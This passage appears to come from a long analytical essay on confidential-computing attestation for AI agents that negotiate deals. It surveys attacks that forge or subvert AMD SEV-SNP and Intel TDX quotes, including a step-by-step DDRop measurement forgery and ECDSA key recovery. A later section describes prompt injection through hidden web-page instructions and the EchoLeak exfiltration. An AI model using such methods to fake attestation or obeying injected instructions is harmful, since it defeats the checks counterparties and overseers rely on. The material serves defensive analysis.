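The success rates are convincing for the chips tested, but the range of hardware is narrow. Mior's team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no machine to test them on. Schlüter and colleagues did not try Fabricked on a rented cloud server because a mistake could have left the server unable to start. All five attacks come from researchers at ETH Zurich. This is a reason to want replication, and the code for Fabricked is public.

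AMD accepted that BREAKFAST and Staleus are attacks that SEV-SNP should prevent. Official severity scores can still look reassuring. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives the RMPocalypse attack's score as 6.0 out of 10. The scoring system lowers the rating when an attack requires administrator privileges, which makes sense for an ordinary server but not here, where the attacker is the administrator.

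Patching each attack separately has not worked for long. AMD's fix for Fabricked did not address Mior, which exploits a different flaw. Mior also succeeded in tests with ciphertext hiding turned on, an optional feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. A more general defence would let the PSP detect when a stored measurement has been replaced. An ordinary integrity code would not be enough, because the PSP would also have to detect when the operator had restored an entire old page.

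### Which operators can do this

If the mill rents a confidential virtual machine, the cloud provider runs the hypervisor, and the mill can't use any of the five attacks. If it rents a whole server, it controls the hypervisor, but cloud providers restrict changes to the firmware, which should rule out Fabricked and Mior but not necessarily the other three.

On its own server, the mill can attempt all of them, as long as the motherboard accepts modified firmware. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker. This doesn't help the bakery much, because that protection is separate from SEV-SNP and an AMD quote contains no evidence of it.

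Evidence that a reputable cloud provider holds the machine would therefore protect the bakery from both software and physical attacks by the mill, but the provider could still carry out either kind.

### How AMD ties keys to firmware versions

A firmware fix would be of little use to the bakery if the mill could keep the old firmware and claim to have the new one. AMD's earlier technology had this weakness because each chip had one fixed signing key. Someone who broke an old version of the firmware could extract the key and sign a quote that named any version.

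For SEV-SNP, AMD designed a chain of hashes to prevent this. Each chip has a secret root seed. In simplified form, for one firmware component with versions numbered 0 to 255,

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ),

where H is a hash function. Firmware of version v receives sᵥ, and the signing key depends on it. Suppose version 3 has a flaw and version 4 fixes it. Someone who breaks version 3 learns s₃ and can hash it to get s₂, s₁ and s₀. But to get s₄ they would have to run the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. Firmware of version 3 can write "version 4" in a quote but can't sign with version 4's key.

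AMD applies this method to three components: the PSP's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the main cores' microcode.

The chain is designed to let newer firmware compute older keys, so an operator can present a machine as less up to date than it is. If the root seed is secret, the machine's firmware is therefore at least as new as the version in its quote.

### The Milan root seed

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how two flaws combined to expose the seed on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP.

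The researchers gained control of the PSP through a flaw in how Milan checks encrypted firmware, which they call MilanLaunchy. AMD's signature covers the encrypted firmware, not the decrypted code. Every Milan chip also uses the same key to protect the decryption process. Someone who has that key can change how the signed file decrypts, and so run code that AMD never approved.

AMD had mentioned this flaw in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. AMD couldn't correct the chip's built-in start-up code, which is fixed at manufacture, and Milan doesn't stop an operator from going back to an old bootloader. So AMD stopped distributing encrypted firmware and raised the bootloader's version number. This was a good use of the hash chain, because someone who exploited the flaw would control the PSP but would receive only the oldest version's secret.

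The other flaw, BadFuse, defeats that defence. The chip stores its root seed in fuses, tiny components that firmware can permanently alter once. After start-up, Milan blocks software from reading these fuses but not from writing to them. The researchers could work out the seed by altering fuses and checking whether the derived key changed. In a separate method, they replaced AMD's root of trust on the chip with their own key and had the PSP run firmware labelled version 255, the version whose secret is the root seed.

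Anyone who has s₂₅₅ can compute the keys for every firmware version, including those AMD hasn't released yet. Asking the mill for newer firmware no longer helps the bakery, because the mill can sign as any version, even on an ordinary computer with no enclave running. The keys that identify a cloud provider offer no independent protection, since AMD delivers them to the chip through a channel secured by the chip's own key.

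The researchers reported BadFuse to AMD in April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD relayed an internal expert's view that no action was necessary, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed. The dependence is real but doesn't justify the conclusion, because BadFuse lets an attacker who controls old firmware imitate new firmware, which AMD introduced the hash chain to prevent.

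The researchers propose write-protecting the fuses and enforcing error checks that Milan includes but leaves switched off. They also suggest deriving the key from the firmware's contents as well as its version number, although an operator could then no longer present a machine as running an older version. For chips already in use, the bakery's safest response is to refuse Milan altogether, which is easy because AMD has a separate intermediate key for each processor family. However, this also turns away every honest mill with a Milan server.

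The researchers tested only one Milan model, the EPYC 7413. MilanLaunchy doesn't work on Zen 4 or Zen 5, which also check the decrypted code. But if those chips also leave their fuses writable, another way of running code on the PSP could expose their seeds.

### Whether Intel TDX does better

No software attack published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have forged a TDX quote, but researchers have found serious flaws in other parts of TDX. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration*, a joint review by Google and Intel, describes a flaw in how TDX moves protected virtual machines between servers. A hostile host could use it to make a virtual machine debuggable after attestation, with an effect similar to that of the debugging attacks on AMD. Intel fixed the flaw.

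Another warning came in November 2026, about the enclave Intel supplies to decide whether a protected virtual machine may migrate to another server. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) lists a flaw that let an attacker bypass this enclave's authentication by spoofing, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The listing doesn't establish that anyone could use the flaw to forge a quote. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did forge TDX quotes, but they needed a device attached to the server's memory.

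TDX's design explains part of the difference. It doesn't use a separate security processor as its root of trust, so Staleus doesn't apply to it. Intel's signed modules and microcode also check the boot firmware's configuration. Google's Project Zero examined whether malicious boot firmware could break TDX and found no weakness.

But TDX has also been harder for researchers to examine. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's routing but gave up because the checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD has published some of its PSP firmware and start-up code, which helped them find Fabricked. Project Zero also said the lack of source code and specifications made TDX harder to evaluate. The bakery can reasonably prefer a TDX quote to an AMD one for now, but the shorter list of software attacks is only weak evidence that TDX is harder to break.

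### What the bakery can learn from a version number

The bakery should set a minimum version for each firmware component listed in a quote. On AMD chips whose seeds are safe, this stops the mill from staying on firmware with a known flaw. Intel publishes data showing whether a machine's versions are current, but the verifier's software still has to reject outdated ones. A service with paying customers on old machines will be tempted to accept outdated versions.

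A minimum version can't protect against flaws that the bakery doesn't know about. The researchers told AMD about RMPocalypse on 3 February 2025, and it became public that October. By then they had also reported Fabricked, BREAKFAST and Staleus. XCA's *BreakFAST* (2026) dates the end of that attack's embargo to 12 May 2026, seven and a half months after the report. So for more than 15 continuous months, AMD and the researchers knew of at least one way to forge quotes that was not public.

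This secrecy is normal and gives AMD time to prepare a fix. But Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw early to install the patch, even though they are the parties the customer wants protection from. If AMD releases the fix before the details, a bakery that always demands the newest version benefits without knowing why.

Demanding the newest version can also leave the bakery with no mill to deal with. AMD's SEV firmware for Mior is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware only in December. The makers then have to adapt and release it, and each owner has to install it. Until that happens, a bakery that insists on the newest version may reject honest mills that have installed everything available to them, but if it allows older versions, it accepts machines on which a published attack may still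 work.

Even on a single machine, a current version number doesn't by itself show that the same version was running when the PSP filled in the table. AMD allows some firmware updates while a server is running, and the attacks on the table take place during start-up. The bakery could ask for a restart after the update, but unless the quote contained evidence of the restart, it would have to take the mill's word for it.

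## Forging a quote with physical access

If the mill keeps B's server in its own office, it can also open the case and work on the hardware undisturbed. A cloud customer worries that a rogue technician might do this, whereas the bakery has to worry about its own counterpart, which owns the machine. Physical attacks therefore matter more for agents like these than for most of the customers Intel and AMD had in mind.

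The attacks below all target memory. A processor's own circuits are hard to reach, but any data that doesn't fit on the chip travels over the memory bus, a set of wires on the motherboard, to modules that plug into sockets. In most of these attacks, the attacker pulls out a module and inserts an interposer, a small circuit board, between the module and its socket.

### What the encryption leaves out

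The processor encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to memory, so someone who steals a memory module can't read the data. Wilke (2025), in a doctoral thesis on how well current enclaves meet their guarantees, describes this encryption as the design's intended defense against physical attacks. But the encryption on server processors lacks two protections.

The encryption is deterministic. Intel's servers use a method called AES-XTS, which turns a 16-byte block P into

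C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T,

where E is encryption with a secret key, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and T depends only on a second key and the block's address. Nothing in the formula changes from one write to the next, so the same value at the same address always gives the same C. Someone watching the bus can't decrypt C but can see when a value repeats. If the value has only a few possibilities, the observer can compile a dictionary that translates each C back into its P.

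The encryption also lacks freshness. Old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, so the processor can't detect whether it is reading the latest version it wrote. If the mill's gate has signed sales of 340 tonnes and an attacker restores an earlier count to its memory, the gate will sign sales that take the true total past 400.

A processor could solve both problems by mixing a counter into the encryption and raising it at every write. An attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data, so the processor would also have to protect the counters, usually with a tree of hashes whose top stays on the chip. Each memory access then requires several others to check the tree. SGX on personal computers had this protection, but Intel left it out of the server version to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe this as a step back in *TEE.fail*.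 Agents benefit from the higher limit, since a model with 7 billion weights takes up 7 GB even at one byte per weight.

### Five attacks in under two years

| Attack | Equipment | Time or access needed | Target | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (late 2024) | About $10 | One visit to alter a memory module | Mainly AMD SEV-SNP | Forged attestation reports |
| WireTap (September 2025) | Under $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Stolen attestation key |
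| Battering RAM (September 2025) | About $50 | One visit to install an interposer | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Altered or replayed enclave memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Stolen Intel key that certifies attestation keys |
| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 in parts | Minutes to install an interposer | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Forged TDX launch measurement |

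(DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.)

The attack in *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) needs no interposer. A small chip on every memory module reports the module's size to the processor. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, manufacturers often fail to protect this chip, and the researchers changed its contents so that the module appeared larger than it was. As a result, two addresses refer to the same memory location. The processor protects one address, but the hypervisor can reach the same memory through the other. On AMD's servers, the operator can use this to replace a stored measurement, as in the software attacks on AMD's memory table.

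AMD responded with firmware that looks for such double addresses when the server starts. Battering RAM gets past this check because its interposer behaves normally during start-up. According to the researchers' website, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), flipping a switch then makes the interposer redirect protected addresses to places the attacker controls. KU Leuven (2025), where most of the team works, puts the cost at under 50 euros.

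Battering RAM's redirection doesn't work on DDR5 because DDR5 formats its commands differently, so for about a month, owners of newer servers could hope that this class of attack had become impractical.

### Stealing a key by watching the bus

WireTap and TEE.fail, both from a group at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploit deterministic encryption. The interposer reads signals without altering them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the group built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They recorded the signals with outdated logic analysers, which engineers use to debug circuits.

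The group's target was a key that makes ECDSA signatures. To sign a message with hash z, the signer picks a new secret number k, derives a public number r from it, and computes

s = k⁻¹(z + rx) mod n,

where x is the private key and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for one signature can rearrange this to find the private key:

x = r⁻¹(sk − z) mod n.

The signing code processes k a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to choose an entry from a table. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k takes 64 choices. Chuang and colleagues compiled a dictionary of the encrypted table entries and matched each choice against it. This gave them k from a single signing operation, and with it the private key.

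The researchers also needed control of the server's software. Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, but the interposer could monitor only one memory channel, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They then forced the processor to fetch the data from memory and paused the enclave at the right moments. The mill controls all this software on its own server.

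Attackers with physical access to a TDX machine stole the key that an Intel enclave uses to certify the machine's attestation keys. They could then create and certify their own attestation keys and sign any measurement on any computer. Intel's verification data rated the machine as fully up to date, so requiring newer firmware would not have helped a verifier. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that verification software gave its highest rating to a forged quote with nonsensical measurements.

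The stolen key also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, although nobody had broken Nvidia's own key. The researchers took a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer and presented it with a forged TDX quote. They then ran two applications without enclave protection, one of them a chat interface for a language model, and both passed the GPU check. A mill could do the same to pass off any model as the one the bakery had agreed to.

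The group also tested systems that already handle money. Using WireTap, they joined Secret Network's test network with a forged quote and received the master secret. Using TEE.fail, they showed on a non-production copy of BuilderNet how an operator could trade ahead of its users without detection. They also took a Secret enclave's private key directly from memory, so protecting Intel's keys would not be enough.

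On AMD's Zen 5 processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside an enclave. This doesn't forge an AMD quote, but it can harm the bakery as much, because the mill could use B's private key to sign offers in B's name even while B's quote is true. AMD's ciphertext hiding doesn't prevent this, because it protects only against the hypervisor.

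### Making a write disappear

DDRop exploits the lack of freshness. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), its designers call it the first attack to alter DDR5 traffic and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. The interposer introduces an error into a write command and then blocks the wire on which the memory module would report it. The module discards the command and keeps the old data, but the processor receives no error report.

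De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to forge a launch measurement. Applied to the mill, the attack works as follows.

1. The mill launches a dishonest version of B. In memory that TDX will later use for one of B's page tables (the tables that say where a program's data lies), the mill leaves data that will decrypt to entries of its choosing.
2. Intel's TDX module sets up the table by writing empty entries. The interposer drops these writes, so the mill's entries remain.
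3. These entries give the dishonest B access to the memory where TDX keeps B's own records, including the launch measurement.
4. The dishonest B replaces its measurement with the honest B's and asks for a report. The TDX module returns a valid report with the false value, which Intel's quoting enclave can then sign.

TDX's four other registers don't stop the attack, because software inside the enclave writes their values. Once the launch measurement is false, the dishonest B can record the same values the honest B would have recorded. The bakery then sees a genuine signature, current firmware, its own challenge and the measurement it expected.

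The attack also threatens agents that other people run on the mill's server. De Meulemeester and colleagues switched another enclave into debug mode, copied its memory and restored the original setting. Each attempt has a 50% chance of working, so at least one of five succeeds about 97% of the time. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode prevents this, but an operator can still forge the measurement of its own enclave. DDRop also interferes with AMD's enclaves, but the team forged the measurement on TDX.

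The $159 is the cost of parts per system in a batch of ten, and excludes research and assembly. The team has published the circuit designs and firmware, so a buyer no longer has to repeat the research.

### Why the manufacturers won't fix it

In Intel's and AMD's view, their enclaves are not meant to stop these attacks. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its earlier statement on physical attacks, and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 among the relevant processors. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. It gave the same answer about Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), and both notices refer to the limits AMD had published with the technology.

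Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how its existing processors encrypt memory, so servers already using them will stay vulnerable to interposers for as long as they run.

The researchers reply that manufacturers and cloud companies sell the technology as protection even from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest staff, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways to get an interposer into a data centre. Chuang and colleagues also criticise blockchain networks, because many let anyone with a valid quote join from anywhere.

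The manufacturers published the limits, and their position is defensible for a customer who rents from a company with guarded buildings. It doesn't help the bakery when the server is in the mill's office, because the mill is the counterparty and has the physical access that the manufacturers exclude from their protections. In that case, it is false to say without qualification that a quote proves which program is running.

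### When forging pays

The Prisoner's Dilemma roughly illustrates how cheap forgery affects cooperation. The payoffs are the same as before: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector whose victim gets 0. Suppose honest agents cooperate only with counterparts whose quotes match an agreed program. Without forgery, this is a program equilibrium, since an owner who submits a defector loses the other side's cooperation.

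A forger keeps that cooperation and defects anyway, which earns 5 per game instead of 3. If forging costs c points and the forger plays n games against honest agents, it pays when

5n − c > 3n, or n > c/2.

At $10 a point, the forger would recover the $159 cost of DDRop's parts in eight games and TEE.fail's $1,000 in 50. These figures exclude labour and access. If the mill also paid an engineer $2,000 to install DDRop and adapt the software, it would need 108 games to break even.

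The cost of the equipment hardly matters for larger deals. If a forged quote improved the mill's price by 1% on a $180,000 flour contract, the mill would gain $1,800, more than 11 times what DDRop's parts cost.

Honest agents can still do well when some of their counterparts cheat. Let f be the share of matching quotes that are forged. An agent that cooperates on every matching quote earns 3(1 − f) on average, because it earns nothing from forgers. An agent that defects openly earns 1. Cooperating is at least as good while

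3(1 − f) ≥ 1, or f ≤ 2/3.

This assumes that forgers always defect and that honest agents recognise open defectors and defect in return. If forgers sometimes cooperated to avoid suspicion, honest agents could tolerate more of them. If honest agents couldn't recognise open defectors, defecting would earn 5 against each honest agent, and cooperation would not be stable at any f.

| Share of quotes forged | Cooperating on a matching quote | Forging, before costs | Defecting openly |
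|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 1 |
| One third | 2 | 3.67 | 1 |
| Two thirds | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |

Nothing in the game itself stops the share of false quotes, f, from rising to the two-thirds limit, where honest agents give up on quotes. At every share in the table, forgers earn 2 − f more per game than honest agents, before costs. This advantage shrinks only from 2 to 1.33 as forgery spreads, so a forger who bought DDRop's parts would still recover the money in 12 games when two thirds of quotes were false.

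The forgery rate the bakery can tolerate also depends on how much a victim loses. In the game, being cheated earns 0, only one point less than mutual defection. If the bakery reveals its price limit to a forger, it may lose much more. If being cheated earns −L instead of 0, cooperating is worthwhile only while f ≤ 2/(3 + L). The bakery can then tolerate forgery in 10% of quotes for L = 17, but in only 1% for L = 197.

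### Making forgery cost more

Revocation makes forging more expensive by limiting how long a stolen key lasts. If each forged game has a chance r of getting the key revoked, the key lasts 1/r games on average and earns the forger an extra 2/r points. Forging is profitable only if this exceeds the cost of the next key. If a new processor costs $1,000, or 100 points, at least one forged game in 50 must lead to revocation to make forging unprofitable. Verifiers can reach that rate only if they notice the fraud and the manufacturer believes them.

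DDRop is harder to deal with because it leaves no stolen key for anyone to find. Intel could revoke the machine's certificate, but someone would first have to report the machine, and its forged quotes look the same as genuine ones.

The bakery can also make forgery unprofitable by never risking more on a deal with an unguarded machine than the forger would have to spend. But the forger's parts cost $159, so the possible gain from cheating on the flour contract would have to stay below about a thousandth of the contract's value. The limit must also apply to the total of a machine's deals, since the mill could cheat a hundred bakeries with the same interposer. A thief could even share a key stolen with TEE.fail among many agents on different computers. Verifiers would therefore need a shared record of how much business each machine's certificate had supported.

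A deposit allows larger deals. By the formula for optimistic schemes, a forger who stands to gain $1,800 and has a 10% chance of exposure must have at least $16,200 at risk to be deterred. The deposit works only if a referee can establish that the quote was false.

Guarding the building does the most to make an attack harder, because the mill then has to bribe or deceive somebody. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls an interposer attack inside a large data centre "loud", since the attackers must bring in equipment, install it on a live system and get the data out. That judgement predates DDRop, which needs one short visit to install a compact board and then runs entirely from software. A $50,000 bribe would still be too much to spend on a flour contract, though not on a secret worth millions.

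The bakery also needs evidence that B's machine is in such a building, which custody endorsements are meant to provide. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, a list of individual processors known to be in secure places. Neither measure helps if somebody stole a key from the server before the server arrived. A hosting company can deal with this by resetting each Intel server on arrival and endorsing only its new identifier, so quotes forged under the old one won't match an endorsement.

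### Finding out how common forgery is

Nobody has published a measured value of f. When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. This is weak evidence that forgery is rare, because the victim of a successful forgery sees a quote that passes verification and perhaps only a slightly worse price.

A group of buyers could get better evidence by offering many sellers decoy deals, in which cheating is profitable but the buyers can detect it afterwards. If 300 randomly chosen sellers with matching quotes all behaved as the measured program should, the buyers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such sellers were forgers who cheat on deals of that size. The buyers would still miss any forger who was waiting for a bigger contract.

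Inspectors could open a random sample of servers without warning and look for interposers. This would catch an installed DDRop or Battering RAM board even if the forger wasn't using it at the time, but it would miss a TEE.fail attacker who had already taken the key and removed the equipment. To find stolen keys, verifiers could pool their records and check whether one machine's certificate was in use at several sites or was attached to more work than one server could do.

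The two firms could also make their own deals checkable. Before negotiating, each would commit to a hash of its private instructions, and each agent would sign its messages. Once the figures were no longer sensitive, an auditor could rerun the measured program on the same inputs and random numbers. A different result would show that B had not run the program in its quote, or that someone else had used its key. The bakery could then give Intel or a referee evidence that doesn't rely on its word. But the audit would not catch a mill that read the bakery's price limit, kept to the program's output, and used what it had learned in next year's negotiations.

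## Whether the agent stays the program that was measured

Even if the mill moves B to a guarded data centre with sound hardware, so that every quote B sends is genuine, the bakery can still be wrong about the agent it is dealing with. B's measured program may not match the source code the bakery read. B may also have changed since launch, its tools may give it false information, and the bakery's connection may end at a different machine.

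### From source code to measurement

The bakery can compare B's source code with B's quote only if the program has a reproducible build, meaning that everyone who follows the build instructions gets the same bytes. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, attempted this comparison for 115 enclave applications, 95 from a list of open-source SGX projects and 21 from the Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces, with one in both groups.

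| Stage | Applications |
|---|---|
| In the sample | 115 |
| Published source code and a reference measurement, or a release from which to compute one | 27 |
| Compiled without the developers' help | 25 |
| Matched the reference using public instructions alone | 7 |
| Matched it after the developers supplied missing details | 3 more |

The other 105 applications, or 91%, failed. This may slightly overstate the failure rate a customer would see, because 59 of the failures published source code but no reference measurement. The researchers had nothing to compare those builds with, whereas the bakery would have the measurement in B's quote. About a quarter of the sample were also academic prototypes, none of which passed. But even among the 27 applications that published a reference, only 37% passed.

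The known obstacles to reproducing the measurements were mostly mundane. The researchers could reproduce the hash of Microsoft's CCF framework only after its developers revealed the name of the folder they had built it in. Gramine's instructions named one version of Linux, but its developers had built the official release on another. Enclave versions of the MongoDB database and the NGINX web server create a new certificate during every build, so no two builds match. Secret Network signs its SGX program with a private key, so outsiders cannot reproduce the measurement. For its newer TDX version, the launch measurement and one of the four later registers matched, but the other three did not, and the researchers could not establish why.

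Build systems designed for reproducibility seem to help. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used them passed, compared with three of the 57 that specified no build system. But developers have to want reproducibility, and 10 of the 12 whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed neither prioritised nor considered it.

The bakery has other options when it can't repeat a build. Wilde and colleagues cite a proposal to compile the program inside an enclave, which then signs a statement about the finished file. The bakery would have to trust that enclave as well as B's. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build for its Private Cloud Compute servers in a public log, and users' devices connect only to servers whose measurements match the log. The log doesn't establish that a build is trustworthy, but it makes it hard for Apple to run a special build for one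 customer unnoticed. For a program as small as the mill's gate, the bakery doesn't need the source code if it has a proof about the compiled code.

### What changes after launch

WhatsApp uses AMD and Nvidia enclaves to run AI on users' messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a pre-launch audit of this system. The auditors found 28 problems, including eight of high severity.

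Meta's enclave loaded a settings file after the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used that file to set LD_PRELOAD, which makes a program load extra code when it starts, and added code that copied every message. The attestation quote would have stayed the same. The measurement also left out the tables in which the host describes the machine's hardware to the operating system. A hostile host could have invented a device in those tables and given it access to the enclave's memory.

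Meta now rejects dangerous settings and checks the tables' signatures during start-up. It fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partially, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concludes that an enclave must either measure each input it loads or treat that input as potentially hostile.

An agent loads a lot after launch, including weights, prompts, notes from earlier sessions and updates. TDX's four run-time registers can cover these files if the measured software hashes each one into a register before using it. Suppose B's software records its scaffold, weights and prompt, whose hashes are h₁, h₂ and h₃. The register starts at R₀ = 0 and then takes the values

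R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ h₁), R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ h₂), R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ h₃).

B's quote contains only R₃, so the mill also sends a log of the three hashes, and the bakery recalculates R₃ from it. The log needs no signature, because a missing or altered entry would lead to a different R₃. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) includes this check in a system that serves private add-ons to a model. The check detects a modified program even if it keeps the approved program's name, because its measurements differ. AMD's SEV-SNP measures only at launch, so on AMD hardware B's own software would have to keep the log and put a hash of it in the 64 bytes it controls.

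The registers don't cover anything the software doesn't hash, such as a file of customer discounts that B's scaffold reads. An outsider can also take control of B without loading any file, by sending it a message that triggers a memory bug in its web library. B's later quotes then look the same as its earlier ones.

Even if the mill can't restore the gate's old memory, it can restore an old copy of the file in which the gate saves Q, the number of tonnes sold. Suppose the mill copies this encrypted file when Q is 340, sells the last 60 tonnes, puts the old copy back and restarts the gate. The file decrypts correctly and the launch measurement is right, but the gate will now sign for 60 more tonnes, which the mill doesn't have. The mill could get the same result without a restart by launching two gates from one file.

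### What comes from outside the enclave

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys how far enclaves protect AI agents. One enclave can hold the agent's model, working memory and passwords, along with the software that checks its tool calls. The attestation quote usually leaves out, or only partly covers, the tools themselves, the document stores the agent searches and its external storage.

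These outside sources matter more for an agent than for ordinary software, because text can redirect a language model. If B reads a web page that contains hidden instructions, B may follow them even though its code and weights still match the quote. Forough and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which one email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out private data without any action by the user. They also report a test of agents without run-time isolation, in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands succeeded.

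B's attestation quote also does not cover other agents that B relies on, such as a haulage firm's agent that it asks for the cost of delivery. B could check the attestation quote from the haulier's agent, and the bakery could confirm from B's source code that B does this. But the haulier's agent may rely on a fourth agent, and Forough and colleagues list attestation along such chains as an open problem.

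The mill's host software can also delay or drop any message, although encryption prevents it from reading or changing them. Suppose the published flour price falls from $440 to $420, which should lower the gate's maximum from $462 to $441. If the host blocks the connection to the price website, a gate that falls back on the last price it received will keep signing at up to $462. On 60 tonnes, this could cost the bakery $1,260.

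The gate can't rely on its clock to refuse old prices, because it gets the time from the same host. A better solution is for the bakery to put the current time in its signed messages. The gate can then reject any price dated more than an hour before the bakery's message.

### Checking one machine and talking to another

Most software connects through Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. Attested TLS adds a quote to it. In simplified form, a connection with the bakery as client and B as server begins with this handshake:

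1. The bakery sends a random number and gˣ.
2. B replies with gʸ. Both sides compute gˣʸ and derive temporary keys for the rest of the handshake.
3. B sends its certificate and signs the exchange with the matching private key.
4. Both sides derive new keys from gˣʸ and the messages so far, and use them to encrypt the actual conversation.

Some designers put the quote in step 3, an approach researchers call intra-handshake attestation. The keys for the conversation don't exist at that point, so the quote can't contain anything derived from them. *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, July 2026) uses ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on protocols, to analyze seven values that designers might put in the quote to tie it to the connection. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) describes how well each method works.

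| Value in the quote | What it ties the quote to | Use reported in July or August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Client's random number from step 1 | None of the keys | Meta's system for WhatsApp |
| 2. Separate challenge from the client | None of the keys | None |
| 3. Early exporter, a value derived from the client's first message | gˣʸ | None |
| 4. Server's public key | None of the keys | None |
| 5. Methods 2 and 3 together | gˣʸ | None |
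| 6. Methods 2 and 4 together | None of the keys | Contrast, Cocos AI and a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype |
| 7. Methods 2, 3 and 4 together | gˣʸ | A draft internet standard |

None of the seven methods ties the quote to the keys that encrypt the conversation, so all of them allow a relay attack. With method 1, an impostor can pass the bakery's random number to the real B and forward B's quote to the bakery. The bakery has then checked B but sends its price limit to the impostor.

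Putting the server's public key in the quote prevents this only if the private key stays inside B's enclave. An impostor with a copy of the private key can sign step 3 itself and get the quote from B. The mill would have a copy if it supplied the key to B after launch. A bug could also leak the key, or poor randomness could make it guessable. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) warn in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that a virtual machine restored to an earlier state may generate the same "random" key twice. They also cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success.

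Researchers disagree about how serious the key-based attack is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats attested TLS as robust if the quote covers session-specific data such as the server's certificate, and as weak if it covers only a random number. It assumes that stealing the private key would take a physical attack. Sardar and colleagues don't accept this assumption, and NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the official description of the flaw in Cocos AI, also involves an attacker who extracts the key. For the bakery, the risk depends on how B's code handles the key. If B generates its own key and the bakery has confirmed that the code never exports it, the attack requires another bug. If the mill supplies the key, it can carry out the attack at any time.

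Sardar and colleagues also argue that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in this technology. Their formal result, which other participants in the internet standards process have reproduced, is stronger evidence than the severity scores they cite. The flaw's official score is 7.5 out of 10 and Fabricked's is 5.9, but the comparison is not convincing because these scores understate attacks by an enclave's own operator, as they did for RMPocalypse.

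Trail of Bits found that the quotes in Meta's system contained no fresh value from the client, so someone who broke into one enclave once could reuse its quote and keys indefinitely. Meta then added the client's random number, which stops such replays but leaves another problem, because it is method 1 in the table. By September, Sardar and colleagues had listed Meta's updated specification under method 6 and considered it still vulnerable, along with Contrast. The Consortium had archived its prototype, and another developer, Privasys, had moved attestation to after the handshake.

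They recommend moving the quote to after the connection is set up. The bakery sends its challenge over the finished connection, and B returns a quote containing a value derived from that connection's keys. An impostor has one connection to the bakery and another to B, with different keys, so B's quote contains the wrong value. Sardar believes that this ties the quote to the keys for the conversation. The bakery must send nothing confidential until the quote arrives.

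Other designs tie the quote more closely to the handshake. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts a hash of the Diffie-Hellman value gʸ in the quote and confirms that gʸ belongs to a connection running inside the enclave. Because y is new for every full handshake, a thief has less time to steal and use it than a long-lived certificate key. *PRA-TLS* (2026) checks that two protected programs can derive the same secret key, which they can do only on the same machine. If someone relays the request to another machine, decryption fails.

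### One day with B

Suppose the bakery checks B's attestation after the handshake at 9:00 and then negotiates with it all day. B generated its key pair at launch and keeps the private key only in memory.

| Time | Event | Would a quote made just afterwards reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | B starts and records its scaffold, weights and prompt | Yes |
| 7:00 | B reads a discount file without recording it | No |
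| 10:00 | B records and loads an add-on that changes its weights | Yes |
| 11:00 | B reads a web page with hidden instructions | No |
| 13:00 | An intruder exploits a bug in B's web library | No |
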